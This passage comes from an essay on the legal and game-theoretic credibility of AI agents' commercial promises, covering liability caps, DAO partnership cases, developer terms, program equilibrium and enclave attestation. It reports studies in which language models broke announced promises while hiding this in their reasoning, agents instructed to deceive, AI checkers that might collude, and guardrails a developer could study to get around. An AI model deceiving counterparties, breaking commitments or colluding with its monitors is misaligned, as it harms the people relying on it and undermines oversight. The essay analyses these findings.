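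Suppose she owns $450,000, of which $150,000 is exempt, and could spare $25,000 a year from her future earnings. Without discharge, the supplier could collect $300,000 now and the other $200,000 over eight years, ignoring interest. Her W would then be $500,000 and her expected loss from breach $420,000, so she would keep the promise. Discharge cancels the $200,000, which lowers her W to $300,000 and her expected loss to $260,000, so she would now do better to break the promise.

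This result is fairly fragile, because bankruptcy makes it harder to borrow and may scare off other suppliers. If those consequences cost her more than another $40,000, she would do better to keep the promise.

Someone who lives comfortably on a spendthrift trust may also have almost nothing that a supplier could collect. The trust pays her from assets that her own creditors cannot touch, and Hansmann and Kraakman point out that she can go through personal bankruptcy and keep receiving the money.

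Marriage also affects how much a creditor can reach. Hansmann and Kraakman found that in Wisconsin and Arizona only creditors of the marriage itself could claim marital property, while in California a creditor of one spouse could pursue all of it. If only one spouse owed the debt for the parts, W would depend on where the couple lived. An automated credit check that only added up a principal's wealth would not account for these rules.

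### Groups that never incorporated

People who run a business together without forming a company may each owe all of its debts. Two recent American disputes about this involved decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Members of a DAO hold digital tokens that give them votes, and much of its business runs as software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger with no central authority. The cases tested whether people could run a business through software and leave nobody liable for it, though they were not about AI agents.

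bZeroX, a limited liability company, ran software for trading digital assets until August 2021, when it transferred control to what became Ooki DAO. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, the founders promoted the change as making the operation enforcement-proof. In a settled order, the CFTC (2022) imposed a $250,000 penalty on the company and its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, for running an illegal trading platform. It found that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which, unlike the company, did not limit its owners' liability, and that the two men were liable for its violations as active members.

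In a statement published by the CFTC, one commissioner objected that the finding about the founders rested on only two contract disputes and one tort case, all between private parties under state law. That may be a good argument against a regulator's penalty, but it would be weak against the supplier's claim, which would itself be a private contract dispute under state law.

The regulator also sued the DAO itself, and nobody defended it in court. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the regulator's allegations as true, as courts do when a defendant fails to appear, and held that the law applied to the DAO as an unincorporated association. McGinley (2023), in *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley*, reported a $643,542 penalty and permanent trading bans. Jason Civalleri,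 a lawyer at the crypto investment firm Grayscale, suggested to Blockworks that nobody appeared because anyone who defended the DAO might have shown that they were a member, and so become personally liable for what it did.

The second case concerned Lido DAO, which pools customers' cryptocurrency, earns rewards on it and keeps a share. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss and sued. A company called Dolphin argued that nobody could sue Lido because it was autonomous software. Chhabria (2024) rejected this in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* because the complaint described votes, a treasury and more than 70 employees, which suggested "an entity run by people". Air Canada's argument about its chatbot failed for a similar reason.

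Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether they mean to or not. General partners are normally jointly and severally liable, so a creditor can collect the whole debt from any one of them. Samuels had therefore also sued four investment firms that held Lido's tokens. Chhabria let the claims go ahead against three of them. Paradigm had bought a tenth of the tokens, Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and Dragonfly $25 million, and the complaint plausibly alleged that each had taken part in running the DAO. He dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because the complaint alleged little more than that it had bought tokens.

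The Lido ruling decided only that the lawsuit could continue. Chhabria left open whether the partnership included only the founders or everyone who held a token. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* notes that in an earlier case about Ooki DAO's predecessor, another California court said holders of the voting tokens could be general partners. It remains unclear how much someone must do to become liable.

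The same reasoning could apply to people who share an AI agent. Suppose two friends set up an agent to buy and resell machine parts, split the profits and never register a company. They may well have formed a partnership, in which case either of them could owe a supplier $500,000 for an order that neither had seen. If a partner is itself a company, though, limited liability ordinarily protects its owners. Someone who won a claim against Paradigm as a partner, for example, could collect from Paradigm but not ordinarily from its owners.

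### One promise from four principals

The table shows the results when the same AI agent places the same order for four different principals. In each case, damages are $500,000, the buyer gains $300,000 from breach, and q and R stay at 0.8 and $20,000. The general partnership has $50,000 in the business, and its two partners have $600,000 and $10,000 of non-exempt wealth.

| Principal | Reachable assets | Expected loss from breach | Does breach pay? | Most the supplier could collect |
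|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole trader | $300,000 | $260,000 | Yes | $300,000 |
| Thinly funded company | $20,000 | $36,000 | Yes | $20,000 |
| Listed company | Billions | $420,000 | No | $500,000 |
| General partnership | $660,000 | $420,000 | No | $500,000 |

The listed company and the thinly funded company both have limited liability, but their promises are at opposite ends of the table. The sole trader has unlimited liability and still cannot make a fully credible promise. If the listed company moved the agent into a subsidiary with $20,000, its row would match the thinly funded company's, unless a court pierced the corporate veil. The supplier therefore needs to know which legal person is buying.

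The partnership's promise is less solid than its row suggests, because the partners have different incentives. The poorer partner would receive half the gain from breach, or $150,000, but could lose only $45,000: his own $10,000, his $25,000 share of the firm's money and perhaps half of R. If he controls the AI agent, he may want to cancel the order and leave his partner to pay. She would have good reason to stop him, but she might not find out in time. Her personal debts can also weaken the promise. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that when an American partnership and its partners are all insolvent, the firm's creditors share the partners' own assets equally with the partners' personal creditors.

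### How people respond to the limits

There is fairly good evidence that promisors pay attention to how much of their wealth others can reach. If Keating was right, the owners in *Walkovszky* divided one fleet among ten companies to limit what claimants could reach. If the CFTC was right, Ooki's founders changed its legal form hoping to avoid enforcement, and its members may have let a $643,542 judgment go through unopposed to protect their own savings. These are a few disputes that reached court or a regulator, so they cannot show how common such behaviour is. But people chose these structures, and people also choose which company will own an AI agent. There is little reason to expect them to be less careful with their money because a program is placing the orders.

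The evidence about counterparties is less direct. Project lenders do consider which company will owe them money. The linen supplier in Hansmann and Kraakman's example would too, but that is an argument about what a sensible supplier would do, without measurements to support it. AI agents could change the counterparty's side of the bargain more than the principal's. An agent that can check a buyer's accounts in seconds might refuse thousands of thinly funded companies that a busy sales manager would have accepted, while an agent that only compares prices might accept them all.

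Lawmakers have sometimes made shareholders liable for debts that a company's own assets could not cover. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, shareholders in many American banks had "double liability". If the bank could not pay its debts, they could lose their investment and also owe up to the par value (face value) of their shares. Under triple liability, they could owe up to twice the par value. From 1849 to 1931, California made shareholders in all corporations liable without limit for their proportion of any unpaid debt.

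These rules would have affected the small company's promise differently. Suppose its shares have a total par value of $100,000 and its shareholders can afford to pay. Double liability would raise W from $100,000 to $200,000, and triple liability to $300,000. The expected loss from breach would be only $180,000 or $260,000, so the company would still gain by breaking its promise. Under California's old rule, the shareholders would together owe the whole missing $400,000, and someone with 5% of the shares would owe $20,000 of it. That would raise W to $500,000, and the company would keep its promise.

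Owners may try to escape such rules by placing a thinly funded company between themselves and the debt. In *Anderson v. Abbott*, which Keating discussed in his dissent, shareholders had exchanged their bank shares for shares in a holding company that could not afford the double liability. The lower court found that they had acted in good faith, but the U.S. Supreme Court made them pay because otherwise such companies could be used to defeat the statute. Unlike in Walkovszky's case, Congress had already set the amount for which bank shareholders were liable. If a legislature set a similar requirement for the owners of companies that use AI agents, a court could rely on *Anderson* to stop them from avoiding it through a subsidiary with $20,000.

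## Do the terms of AI companies lower the cap further?

The developer of an AI model is often much richer than the small company whose agent runs on it, so an unpaid supplier might hope to collect from the developer instead. The developer's terms of service make this harder, even though the supplier usually hasn't agreed to them.

### Who has agreed to what

Up to three contracts connect the developer to the supplier. The developer sells access to its model to an operator, the operator sells the finished agent to the purchasing company, and the company's agent agrees on a price with the supplier. Each contract can cap liability, but the cap generally limits only claims between the parties to that contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, are an agreement between Anthropic and the business that buys its services. If the small company refuses to pay for the parts, the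 supplier's $500,000 claim against it is the same whatever the cap on Anthropic's liability to the company.

The supplier could try to avoid the cap by suing the developer directly, but it would need a legal ground that does not depend on a contract, most obviously negligence. Courts are generally reluctant to make one business pay for another's purely financial losses when the two never dealt with each other. In the running example, the developer has also done nothing wrong, since the agent ordered the right parts.

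The developer's terms matter more when the agent itself causes the loss. If the agent misreads a drawing and orders the wrong parts, the company still owes the supplier, but it may have a claim against the developer. A right to recover $400,000 would be an asset that the company's creditors could reach, and would raise W from $100,000 to $500,000. But the terms usually leave the company with a far smaller claim.

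Some counterparties do agree to a developer's cap. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, limits its total liability to $1,000 in its *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which apply to merchants that supply it with product information. If a merchant loses money on an order from a ChatGPT user's agent, this cap may apply to its claim against OpenAI, but the merchant could still pursue the user for the full amount.

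### A $50,000 mistake on a $20 subscription

Suppose a woman pays $20 a month for an AI agent, and after a year it mistakenly orders $50,000 of custom furniture that she cannot return. If the order binds her and the developer is at fault, how much of the loss could she recover from the developer?

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) limit its liability to $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) count only six months of fees. The figures for Google come from Loyal Agents (2026), a project that compared the terms of four consumer AI products in April 2026.

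| Consumer terms | Effective date | Cap (whichever is greater) | Most she could recover | Loss she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 January 2026 | $100 or 12 months' fees | $240 | $49,760 |
| Google | 22 May 2024 | $200 or 12 months' fees | $240 | $49,760 |
| Anthropic | 8 October 2025 | $100 or six months' fees | $120 | $49,880 |

She might well recover less. OpenAI excludes indirect losses. Anthropic disclaims direct losses too, as far as the law allows, so its $120 cap applies only if that disclaimer fails. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $240, although OpenAI lets customers take individual claims to a small-claims court instead of arbitration.

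A cap based on fees doesn't depend on the size of the promises an agent can make. An agent on the same $20 subscription could order a $30 book or a $50,000 kitchen. The customer would have to pay about $4,167 a month to raise OpenAI's cap to $50,000.

The furniture maker can still claim the whole $50,000 from her. If she has $60,000 in savings that creditors can reach, the maker is paid in full and the developer's cap hurts only her. If she has $15,000, the maker could collect at most $15,240, including the full $240 she could recover from the developer. The developer's cap therefore affects the counterparty only when the principal cannot pay the claim alone.

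### What business customers can recover

Business customers usually pay more and so have higher caps. Anthropic's commercial terms, as of November 2026, limit each side's liability to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 used the same period. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that a newer edition took effect on 1 January 2026. An automated summary in its *OpenAI Business Terms* also gives a 12-month cap for that edition.

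If the small company spends $12,000 a year on its AI agent, a successful claim over the wrong parts would raise its W to at most $112,000. The company would still owe the supplier at least $388,000.

The two developers differ on when the cap applies. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes three exceptions from OpenAI's newer edition, unchanged from the 2025 text: gross negligence or wilful misconduct, indemnities, and the customer's duty to pay its bills. Anthropic's only exception is for indemnities. If a developer's gross negligence caused the agent to order the wrong parts, the company could claim its full loss from OpenAI but only a year's fees from Anthropic, unless the law overrode Anthropic's cap.

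An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from an outsider's claim. Both developers indemnify business customers against claims that their services infringe intellectual property, for example if a writer sues the customer over text the model produced. These indemnities do not cover a supplier's claim for payment for parts.

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept less liability for products still in testing. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and OpenAI accepted none in its 2025 agreement. If a customer that pays Anthropic $2 million a year moved its purchasing agent to a beta service, the most it could recover from Anthropic could drop from $2 million to $1,000.

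An operator can offer its customers more than the developer offers it, but it must pay the difference itself. Loyal Agents notes that a company selling an agent may accept duties that the model's developer does not. Suppose an operator pays the developer $100,000 a year and accepts liability of up to $50,000 to each customer. If one agent fails through the developer's fault, the operator might recover the whole $50,000. If a flaw in the model affects 40 customers in the same week, the operator could owe $2 million and recover only $100,000. This is plausible because all the customers rely on the same model. The loss could easily bankrupt a start-up, leaving its customers with little more than if it had promised them nothing.

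### Responsibility returns to the customer

Developers also make customers responsible for what happens on their accounts. Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer "responsible for all activity under its account", and its consumer terms make the user responsible for all actions its services take for them. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make users responsible for what its agentic features do on their behalf, including purchases. Users are also "solely responsible" for actions they take through apps that connect ChatGPT to outside websites, such as requesting a table at a restaurant.

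A supplier cannot ordinarily enforce these clauses, because they are promises to the developer. They may still be useful evidence if a company argues, as Air Canada did, that its AI system was responsible for its own actions, because the company will have accepted responsibility for the agent's transactions in writing. Loyal Agents also quotes a clause from OpenAI's business agreement under which OpenAI and its customers are not each other's agents. That clause concerns the relationship between the two companies and does not settle whether an order placed by the software binds the customer.

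Customers often have to indemnify the developer as well. Anthropic's business customers must cover third-party claims related to the customer's inputs or to prohibited uses. OpenAI's 2025 business agreement also required customers to cover claims related to applications they built. OpenAI's consumer terms require an indemnity only from businesses and organisations, but Anthropic's require one from every user, for claims related to almost any use of its services. In both companies' business agreements, the cap does not apply to indemnities. A customer could therefore owe the developer far more than a year's fees over a supplier's lawsuit, but could recover at most a year's fees for an agent's ordinary mistake.

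Suppose the supplier somehow won $500,000 from the developer, and the small company had to indemnify the developer. The supplier would be paid in full, but the company has only $100,000, so the developer would lose the other $400,000.

The indemnity could hurt the supplier if the supplier sued the developer and lost. Suppose the developer spent $50,000 on its defence and the company had to cover this. The supplier and the developer would then both have claims on the company's $100,000. If they shared it in proportion to their claims, the supplier would get about $91,000 and the developer about $9,000. The developer's terms would therefore lower the cap on the agent's promise, but only by about 9%.

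### Caps in the principal's own terms

A principal can weaken its agent's promises more by capping its liability in its own contracts with counterparties, because this lowers L directly. A moderate cap may be harmless. The buyer with $1 million will keep its promise as long as its maximum liability is above $350,000. With a cap of $400,000, its expected loss from breach is $340,000, which is more than the $300,000 it would gain. With a cap of $300,000, its expected loss falls to $260,000, so it breaches.

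Neither cap would affect the small company's promise, since the supplier could never collect more than $100,000 from it anyway.

Many contracts also exclude indirect losses, which affects some promises more than others. Courts would generally treat the supplier's $500,000 loss as direct, so the exclusion would not affect it much. But suppose the supplier's AI agent promises a factory a $2,000 replacement part by Monday, the part arrives late, and the factory loses $200,000 of production. Most of that loss is probably indirect, so the exclusion might reduce L to about $2,000. If the supplier could gain $10,000 by serving someone else first, it would deliver late unless its relationship with the factory were worth more than about $8,400.

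A company that relies on such a clause has to show that it was part of the contract, which Air Canada failed to do with its tariff. A company could have a similar problem if its agent agrees to a deal by message without mentioning the company's standard terms. If the terms do apply, a supplier's own AI agent might find the cap, even in forty pages of terms, and ask for a higher cap or a higher price.

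### Clauses that courts will not enforce

The law limits how far developers can cap their liability. California law governs OpenAI's American consumer terms and most of Anthropic's business contracts, and section 1668 of the state's Civil Code voids contracts that excuse someone from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury to others. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* cover individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and Irish law governs Anthropic's business contracts there. In the EU, unfair standard terms do not bind consumers, so a $240 cap on a $50,000 loss would be easier to challenge.

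These rules mostly protect whoever accepted the clause. If a court struck out the developer's cap, the woman with the unwanted furniture could claim more than $240 from the developer, but she would still have to prove it was at fault. The furniture maker would benefit only if she could not pay without that money.

Businesses get less protection from liability caps than consumers do. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, generally lets the parties limit damages. Courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable limit, but they rarely do so when the party challenging it is an experienced business. If a supplier accepted a $50,000 cap, a court would therefore probably uphold it.

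If a court struck out that cap, the buyer with $1 million would again have good reason to keep its promise, but the small company would still cancel the order.

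## Does an inherited cap bring AI credibility down to the human level?

The argument that it does has three steps:

1. In law, an AI agent's promise is its principal's promise.
2. A counterparty cannot collect more on that promise than the principal's reachable assets.
3. Therefore, in law, an AI agent can commit to no more than its principal could without it.

Both premises are roughly right. The first fails when a court refuses to attribute the agent's words to the company. The supplier then has no one to sue, so the agent's promise is worth less than the company's own. The second has exceptions, such as when a court pierces the corporate veil and holds an owner liable, but the owner's assets are limited too.

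The conclusion is strongest for promises to pay. The supplier has a claim against the same $100,000 whether an AI agent, a human buyer or the owner places the small company's order, even if the AI agent is more honest than the human buyer. An AI agent acting for a listed company inherits a far higher cap than most individuals have, but so does any employee who signs for that company. The fair comparison is with a human acting for the same principal, and liability gives the AI agent no advantage over that human.

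An inherited cap does not by itself show that AI agents are no more credible than people. That conclusion assumes that liability is the only thing that makes promises credible. The argument must also account for principals who change their agents, firms that run many agents at once, and people who use AI agents to make promises of their own.

### Promises that a program keeps

A promise can be credible because whoever made it cannot break it. People can rarely show that they are unable to break a promise, but a program's behavior follows from its code, which another party can read.

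Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) applied this to the prisoner's dilemma, the game Salib and Goldstein's buyer and seller were playing. The payoffs are the same (3 each if both perform, 1 each if both cheat, 5 for a lone cheat), but there is no court. Each side submits a program that chooses for it, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. Suppose both sides submit a program that performs if the other program's text is identical to its own, and cheats otherwise.

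The two texts match, so both programs perform and each side gets 3. If the buyer instead submits a program that always cheats, the texts no longer match, so the seller's program cheats too and the buyer gets 1. Any other program would also differ from the seller's, so the buyer would get 1 at best. The same is true for the seller, so neither side can gain by changing its program alone. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium.

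This works even if neither side has any money. A court deters breach by making the cheater pay, whereas these programs remove the gain from cheating, because nobody ever gets the payoff of 5. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain many other outcomes in many other games, provided only that each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down. The copy-matching program is older, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds it in work by McAfee from 1984.

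Copy-matching, in which a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, is too fragile for commerce. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that such a program will defect against a copy that differs only by a comment in the code. Agents that two companies bought from different vendors would never cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this problem with programs that reason about what the other program will do. These programs can cooperate with programs whose code differs from theirs, and they never cooperate with one that defects.

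*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of this kind called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two DupocBots cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. "Both programs cooperate" is such a statement, because if a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find it and cooperate.

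In practice, programs have found it hard to analyse each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 where each entry received its opponent's source code. The analysis failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored the code and played at random.

Language models are better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. The models did worse on programs that acted partly at random, as AI agents built on language models often do.

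A counterparty may also know something about an agent without seeing its code, such as which company made the model. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program only a belief about its opponent. In their simulated prisoner's dilemmas, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more they cooperated. They regard this as both a benefit and a danger, since AI systems meant to check one another might collude instead.

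### Showing which program is running

Reading a published program is little use if the other side runs a different one. Remote attestation is a way to check this. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used it to let an agent's users confirm that a published guardrail, a program that screens the agent's output, had run.

The agent's developer loads the guardrail into an enclave, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software. As the guardrail's code loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the code does. Each time the agent replies to a user, the hardware signs a document containing that fingerprint and a second fingerprint of the request and reply. The user computes the expected fingerprint from the guardrail's published code, compares it with the code fingerprint in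 the document, and checks the signature with a key that the hardware platform publishes.

Jin and colleagues tried this on a working agent. They altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the agent's reply 100 times, and the check detected every change. The enclave made the guardrail and the agent's replies 25% to 38% slower. The machine cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with one cent for an ordinary one.

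A valid attestation proves fairly little by itself, so Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. The guardrail's fingerprint did not cover the agent, which the developer could keep secret. One of the guardrails they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer could study the published code to find ways around it.

The user must also trust the hardware's maker. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends on this trust, on how well the enclave works, and on whether the list of approved software is up to date. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that a company with secret code can prove that a computation ran correctly, but attestation alone cannot prove that the code is trustworthy. Still, attestation can reveal problems that an identity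 check would miss. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent with valid credentials may be running a tampered model.

A harder problem for promises is that the supplier can know which model is running without knowing what it will do. Anyone can read Tennenholtz's one-line program and see when it will cheat, but nobody can tell from a language model's billions of parameters whether it will honour an order in March. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) therefore proposes attesting to behaviour by checking an agent's observed actions against the job it has permission to do. Another option is to put a small, readable program around the model, like the one Ciliberto and colleagues propose for the family's passport. The counterparty can then rely on that program without predicting the model.

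### How AI agents treat promises

Without such a program, a counterparty has to judge an agent by how similar agents have behaved, and the evidence so far is discouraging. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in six games with three to five players. The model saw every player's public announcement, including one made in its own name, and then chose its real action in private. In one game, each of three players has five tokens to keep or put into a common pool, which grows by half and is split equally. If a player announced that it would contribute all five tokens but kept them, it would gain 2.5 tokens and each of the others would lose 2.5.

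On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would hurt the group. In most cases, the models did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

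These numbers probably overstate how often a company's AI agent would break its word. The researchers wrote the announcements themselves, told the models to maximise their payout, and set no penalty for breaking a promise. A company that wanted its agent to be trusted would give it different instructions. But the supplier usually can't see those instructions, so it can't rule out that they resemble the ones in the experiment.

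An agent may also promise something it cannot do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes this from breaking a feasible promise, because the failure is already certain when the agent speaks. For example, an agent might promise to check on a shipment on Friday when it has no way to restart itself after the conversation ends. The principal could still be liable, but the threat of liability would not make the agent keep that promise.

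*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what makes language models cooperate. Six models played four games in which each player gains by cheating, and the researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They scored the results from 0%, if everyone cheated, to 100%, if everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Players see a changing partner's past actions | 32% |
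| Players see that partner's record and its past partners' records | 23% |
| Same players meet repeatedly | 59% |
| Players may let a mediator with a published plan act for them | 70% |
| Players may agree payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

The payments worked best, which supports the idea that enforceable liability matters for AI agents too. But the agreed payments in these games always went through and no player was too poor to pay, so the experiment shows how contracts perform without a cap. The mediator's 70% is better evidence on whether promises can be credible without liability, because the mediator moved no money between players. Each player could read the mediator's plan in advance and knew the mediator would follow it. This arrangement resembles Tennenholtz's programs and did nearly as well as the payments.

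Glass also found that published strategies help cooperation. He wrote nine strategies in plain English for a game in which one player decides whether to share a sum or keep it all. A language model read both players' strategies and determined what the deciding player's strategy required. The strategy that shared only with those who would share with it ranked first. The one that never shared ranked last, because only the strategy that always shared would share with it. Glass chose the strategies himself, so the ranking may not hold for other strategies. The language model applied every strategy as written, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another.

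### The principal can change the program

Real principals can do that. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a model, a harness that turns the model's output into actions, and a scaffold that gives it tools and memory. The harness may also include checkpoints where a person has to approve the next step. To keep its agent's conduct from changing, a company would have to freeze all three, along with the agent's instructions and account access. It may not be able to, because the developer can update or withdraw the model. In Jin and colleagues' test, the agent reached its model over an outside connection, so the attestation did not cover the model.

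Tennenholtz noted in passing that the computer running the programs need not have authority to carry out what they choose. This is a serious problem for the supplier, because the buyer's program may choose to pay while the finance director refuses to release the money.

The company could promise not to interfere with its agent, but the same $100,000 would back that promise too. Cancelling the order gains the company $300,000 whether it cancels openly or reprograms the agent first. For the agent's conduct to be reliable, something has to be beyond the company's control, such as hardware that someone else runs or money the company has already handed over.

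Some promises remain credible even if the principal can switch the agent off. Suppose the supplier has a secret manufacturing process, and the company wants to check its quality before ordering. The company sends an AI agent that runs in an enclave on the supplier's premises, inspects the process, reports only "pass" or "fail", and then deletes everything. As with the cancelled order, suppose the secret is worth $300,000 to the company and its loss would cost the supplier $500,000. A bare promise of secrecy from the small company would not be credible, because the company would take the secret and the supplier could expect to recover only $80,000. But if the agent can send out only its verdict, the company's wealth hardly matters, and switching the agent off would not reveal the secret.

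Switching off the agent therefore breaks promises to do something, such as paying in March, but usually not promises not to do something. The arrangement depends on the enclave's security. If the company had a 10% chance of bypassing it and taking the secret, the supplier would face an expected loss of $50,000 before any compensation. The supplier might accept that risk for a large enough order.

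A principal can also discard an agent's reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep trading honestly or cheat once and start again from a worse position, for example under a new name. Reputation deters cheating only if starting again is expensive. Suppose an agent's account earns $2,000 a month, and a replacement would earn half as much for six months before catching up. Cheating then costs only $6,000 in lost business, however many years of good reviews the old account had. This is mainly a problem where counterparties cannot tell who owns the agent, since a company that trades under its own name would still risk its own reputation.

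In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, two AI agents wrote programs to play against each other over ten rounds. Before each new round, each agent could read the other's previous program and write a new one of its own. An agent could therefore submit a reassuring program in one round and a different one in the next. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the agents relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds.

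The agents that the researchers told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In an evolutionary simulation of such a population, both cooperative and deceptive agents could survive in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that maximised their own score displaced both. Readable code therefore doesn't guarantee honest dealing when the players can rewrite it.

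Companies have good reason to keep the power to overrule their agents, since outsiders can trick an agent into bad bargains. A company that could not stop its agent would be easier to trust, but outsiders could also exploit it more easily. The supplier should probably assume that a buyer can change its agent unless the buyer can show otherwise.

### A thousand promises on one balance sheet

The three-step argument covers only one promise at a time, but a firm can run many copies of an AI agent at once, and the same assets have to cover all their promises. Suppose a firm with $5 million runs 1,000 agents, and each promises a different customer $50,000. If ten agents fail for unrelated reasons, the customers' claims total $500,000 and the firm pays them in full. But if a flaw that all the agents share makes them all break their promises, the claims total $50 million and each customer gets only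 $5,000.

A customer cannot tell these risks apart from the agents' failure rate alone. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of failing, about ten will fail, and almost certainly no more than the 100 that the firm can cover. A customer whose agent fails can then expect full payment. If there is instead a 1% chance that all the agents fail together, each customer faces the same 1% risk of a broken promise but would lose $45,000 if it happened. The expected shortfall per customer rises from practically zero to $450.

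The firm's incentives also change. Suppose it would gain $30,000 by breaking any one of these promises, and customers enforce 80% of their claims. Breaking one promise would cost it $40,000 on average, so it would keep any single promise. But it cannot lose more than $5 million in total, and it would gain slightly more than that by breaking 167 promises. Reputation aside, the firm would do better to break 167 or more promises at once than to keep them all. A customer who checked only the firm's assets and her own contract would think she was safe.

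Firms with human staff can also promise more than they own, and a bad policy can make a thousand salespeople fail together. AI agents mostly make these problems larger and more likely. A firm can add 1,000 agents in an afternoon, while hiring 1,000 employees would take months. Because the agents all run on the same model, they are also more likely than employees to make the same mistake.

Some indirect evidence suggests that language models fail alike. In Tewolde and colleagues' games with no added arrangement, all the recent models cheated almost every time, whichever company had built them. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The recent models were all doing what the researchers had told them to do, so this shows that they respond to an incentive in the same way, but not how often a hidden flaw would affect all of one firm's agents at once.

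The inherited cap is therefore worse than the argument suggests, because all of a principal's agents share one balance sheet. An AI agent can commit to no more than its principal could, and when the principal has many agents, each agent's promise may be backed by much less.

### People can use the same devices

A person or a human-run company can also use an AI agent to make a promise, which is what AI agents are for in practice. Many commitment devices do not need a computer. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and government constitutions as "programs" if the other players can inspect them. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives two older examples. A legal contract commits each side on condition that the other side commits too. A shop that promises to match its competitors' prices commits itself to a response, and if every shop does this, they may all end up charging the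 monopoly price.

If people can use AI agents to commit themselves, the important gap may be between rich and poor principals. This is clearly true for promises that depend on liability. A listed company can make a credible $500,000 promise with or without an AI agent, and the small company cannot make one either way.

Promises enforced by a program could narrow that gap. The enclave that Jin and colleagues rented would cost about $1,700 a year if it ran all the time, which most small companies could afford. It would also help a small company more than a listed one, because the listed company's promise to protect the supplier's secret was already fairly credible, while the small company would gain access to a deal it couldn't otherwise get. If the enclave failed, though, the supplier could still collect only $100,000 from the small company.

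Buying the device may be easier than using it well. Among strategies whose names Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had hidden, a small Qwen model predicted 75% correctly and o4-mini predicted 88%. In Tewolde and colleagues' games with agreed payments, GPT-4o scored 45% and one version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 114%. The Gemini score is more than full cooperation would have given it, so it came at other players' expense. A small company with a weak agent might misread a counterparty's program or agree to poor terms. The gap could then reopen between principals with good agents and those with bad ones.

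There are still some promises that no one can make credibly, because no agent can carry them out. A surgeon can have an AI agent manage her payments to a lender, but the agent cannot keep her working at the same hospital for ten years. The agent helps only when she can delegate the act itself and give up the power to revoke that delegation.

For the $900,000 payment, the inherited cap removes whatever advantage the AI agent seemed to have, because the supplier is relying on the company's money, and a human buyer would offer the same money and perhaps some of his own. The AI agent keeps its advantage in the inspection, even when it works for a company with $100,000. A human inspector would remember what he saw, so the supplier would have to rely on his honesty or on what it could recover from him and his employer. An AI agent that can report only one word and then deletes the rest of what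 it saw is more credible.

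## Can money set aside in advance take an AI agent's promise past the cap?

The supplier hesitates over the $900,000 order because the only company it could sue has $100,000. The company, or someone else who wants the deal to go ahead, could fix this by handing over money before the supplier starts work. The supplier would then rely less on what the company still owns when the bill falls due.

### Who holds the money

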